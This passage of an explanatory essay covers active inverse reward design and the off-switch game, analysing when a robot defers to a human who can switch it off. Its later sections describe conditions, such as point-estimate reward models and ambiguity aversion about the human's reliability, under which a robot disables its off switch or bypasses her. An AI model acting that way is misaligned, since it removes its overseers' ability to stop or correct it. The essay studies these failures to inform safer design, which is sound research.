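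In one example, Alice's agent buys plane tickets. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She sets weights only for price and layovers. The agent picks the right flight in training, a 7-dollar nonstop, so she never mentions overnight flights. The agent then asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight and the other a 6-dollar overnight flight. She would prefer the 7-dollar flight to either, but by choosing the reward that buys the 8-dollar flight, she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

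The agent picks the set of rewards $Q$ with the highest expected information gain. If $w$ is Alice's choice, $r^*$ the true reward and $H$ the entropy, the gain is

$$H[w \mid Q] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,H[w \mid Q, r^*]$$

The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what the designer will choose. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the true reward. Subtracting the second term gives a low score to questions she would answer almost at random. If two equally likely hypotheses predict opposite answers and she never errs, the gain is $\log 2\approx0.69$. The gain falls to 0.37 if she is right 90% of the time, and to 0 if she guesses.

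Information gain measures how much the robot will learn from an answer, not how much better it will do as a result. A perfect answer about lava always gains 0.69, even if every remaining route avoids lava and the answer is therefore useless. The gain also doesn't depend on the robot's attitude to uncertainty, so a neutral robot and a maxmin robot with the same posterior would ask the same questions. A question's importance matters only indirectly, because the method assumes that Alice makes more mistakes when the options differ little in true reward. Even then, only the stakes in the training environment count, and these may differ from the stakes later.

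The agent can ask Alice two kinds of question. In a discrete query, it asks her to compare a short list of complete reward functions. It builds the list by adding whichever candidate raises the information gain most. But two rewards that differ in many ways can be hard to compare. In a feature query, the agent fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few herself, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

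The researchers tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and navigating a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured the regret of a neutral agent, which planned with its average reward, in new environments. Even randomly chosen small queries gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions actively lowered regret further, and the quick way of building a query did as well as a search through 10,000 random ones. The agent could also learn a reward with interactions between features while asking only about linear rewards. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident while still having high regret, and so would see little reason to ask more.

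The simulated designers made exactly the kind of errors that the method assumes, but real designers may not. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method learns nothing about features that never occur in training, such as lava.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) addresses this by having the robot ask its designer again with each new batch of environments. After each batch, the robot updates its posterior and plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of each state's reward. Despite the name, this is ambiguity aversion, as with the planner in inverse reward design, and it penalises each state separately.

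In small grid worlds, again with simulated answers, the robot came close to optimal behaviour after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the original method. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, cautious planning gave lower but less variable returns than planning with the average reward. Once the robot had found the true reward, both ways of planning were optimal, so caution was useful mainly while the robot waited for answers.

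Other methods use different criteria for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent compares its own worst case with what its mentor might achieve, and *AERO* bases the decision on disagreement between reward models. Neither criterion measures what an answer is worth, and disagreement doesn't measure how much is at stake.

### Letting the designer switch the agent off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can let a person make the final decision, instead of asking her a question and then deciding for itself what to do with the answer. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to her, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

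If she allows the action exactly when $U \ge 0$, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0. Its advantage over the better of the other two choices is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

This is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative. Suppose the robot takes the dry road instead of crossing the lava field if Alice stops it. Crossing the lava is worth 6 more than stopping under A and 4 less under B. With even odds, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3. The advantage of waiting is 2, which equals what a perfect answer is worth to the neutral robot. If the robot is 99% sure that Alice doesn't mind lava, the advantage shrinks to 0.04, but the robot still waits.

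That small advantage disappears easily if Alice makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong way with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $3 - 5\varepsilon$ at even odds, so the robot waits as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. At 99% confidence, it waits only if she errs less than about 0.7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

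$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot act, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random as often as she overrules the robot. The first term is larger when her decisions depend more on $U$ and when the robot has more to learn from them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

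A robot that sees no uncertainty in its reward has no reason to defer to someone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who tells a robot some of her preferences, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot fits a model of her utility, then compares the expected payoffs of serving a new recipe, keeping the old one and letting her decide. If the model gives only a point estimate, and she sometimes picks the worse of two similar recipes, the expected payoff of letting her decide is a weighted average of the two recipes' payoffs. That is always less than the payoff of the better recipe, so the robot never defers. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. Their warning applies to reward models that output only the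 average reward. The average may be all that a neutral robot needs to choose a route, but it also needs the spread of possible rewards to know when to let Alice decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their model, the robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

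Neth argues that ambiguity aversion removes the guarantee that a robot will defer, because it can make the robot avoid information. Neth also notes that many people are sensitive to ambiguity and may want their assistants to share that attitude, so engineers may not want to simply build robots that maximise expected utility instead. Even a robot that is neutral about ambiguity may have the same problem. Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, but Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that doubts its own updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

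In the basic game, though, ambiguity aversion about the reward isn't enough to make the robot act without consulting Alice. If she never errs, waiting is worth 6 under A and 0 under B, which is at least as good as acting or stopping under either hypothesis. A maxmin robot is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off, since both have a worst case of 0, and it ranks acting last because its worst case is −4. If asking reduces the payoff even slightly, the robot will switch itself off without asking, which makes it less useful but doesn't disable its off switch.

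Ambiguity about Alice's reliability is more dangerous. Suppose again that the robot trusts its even odds on whether she minds lava, but knows only that she is right between 50% and 90% of the time. Waiting is then worth between 0.5 and 2.5, and acting is worth 1. A neutral robot that puts her accuracy at 70% values waiting at 1.5 and lets her decide. The maxmin robot compares 0.5 with 1 and crosses the lava without letting her stop it. It could ignore an ordinary answer, but it can't wait and then ignore Alice, because pressing the switch stops it. If the odds that she minds lava are also fully ambiguous, the worst case is −2 for waiting and −4 for acting, so the robot switches itself off. An engineer who makes the robot cautious about Alice's judgment but not about its own estimate of her wishes therefore gives it a reason to bypass her.
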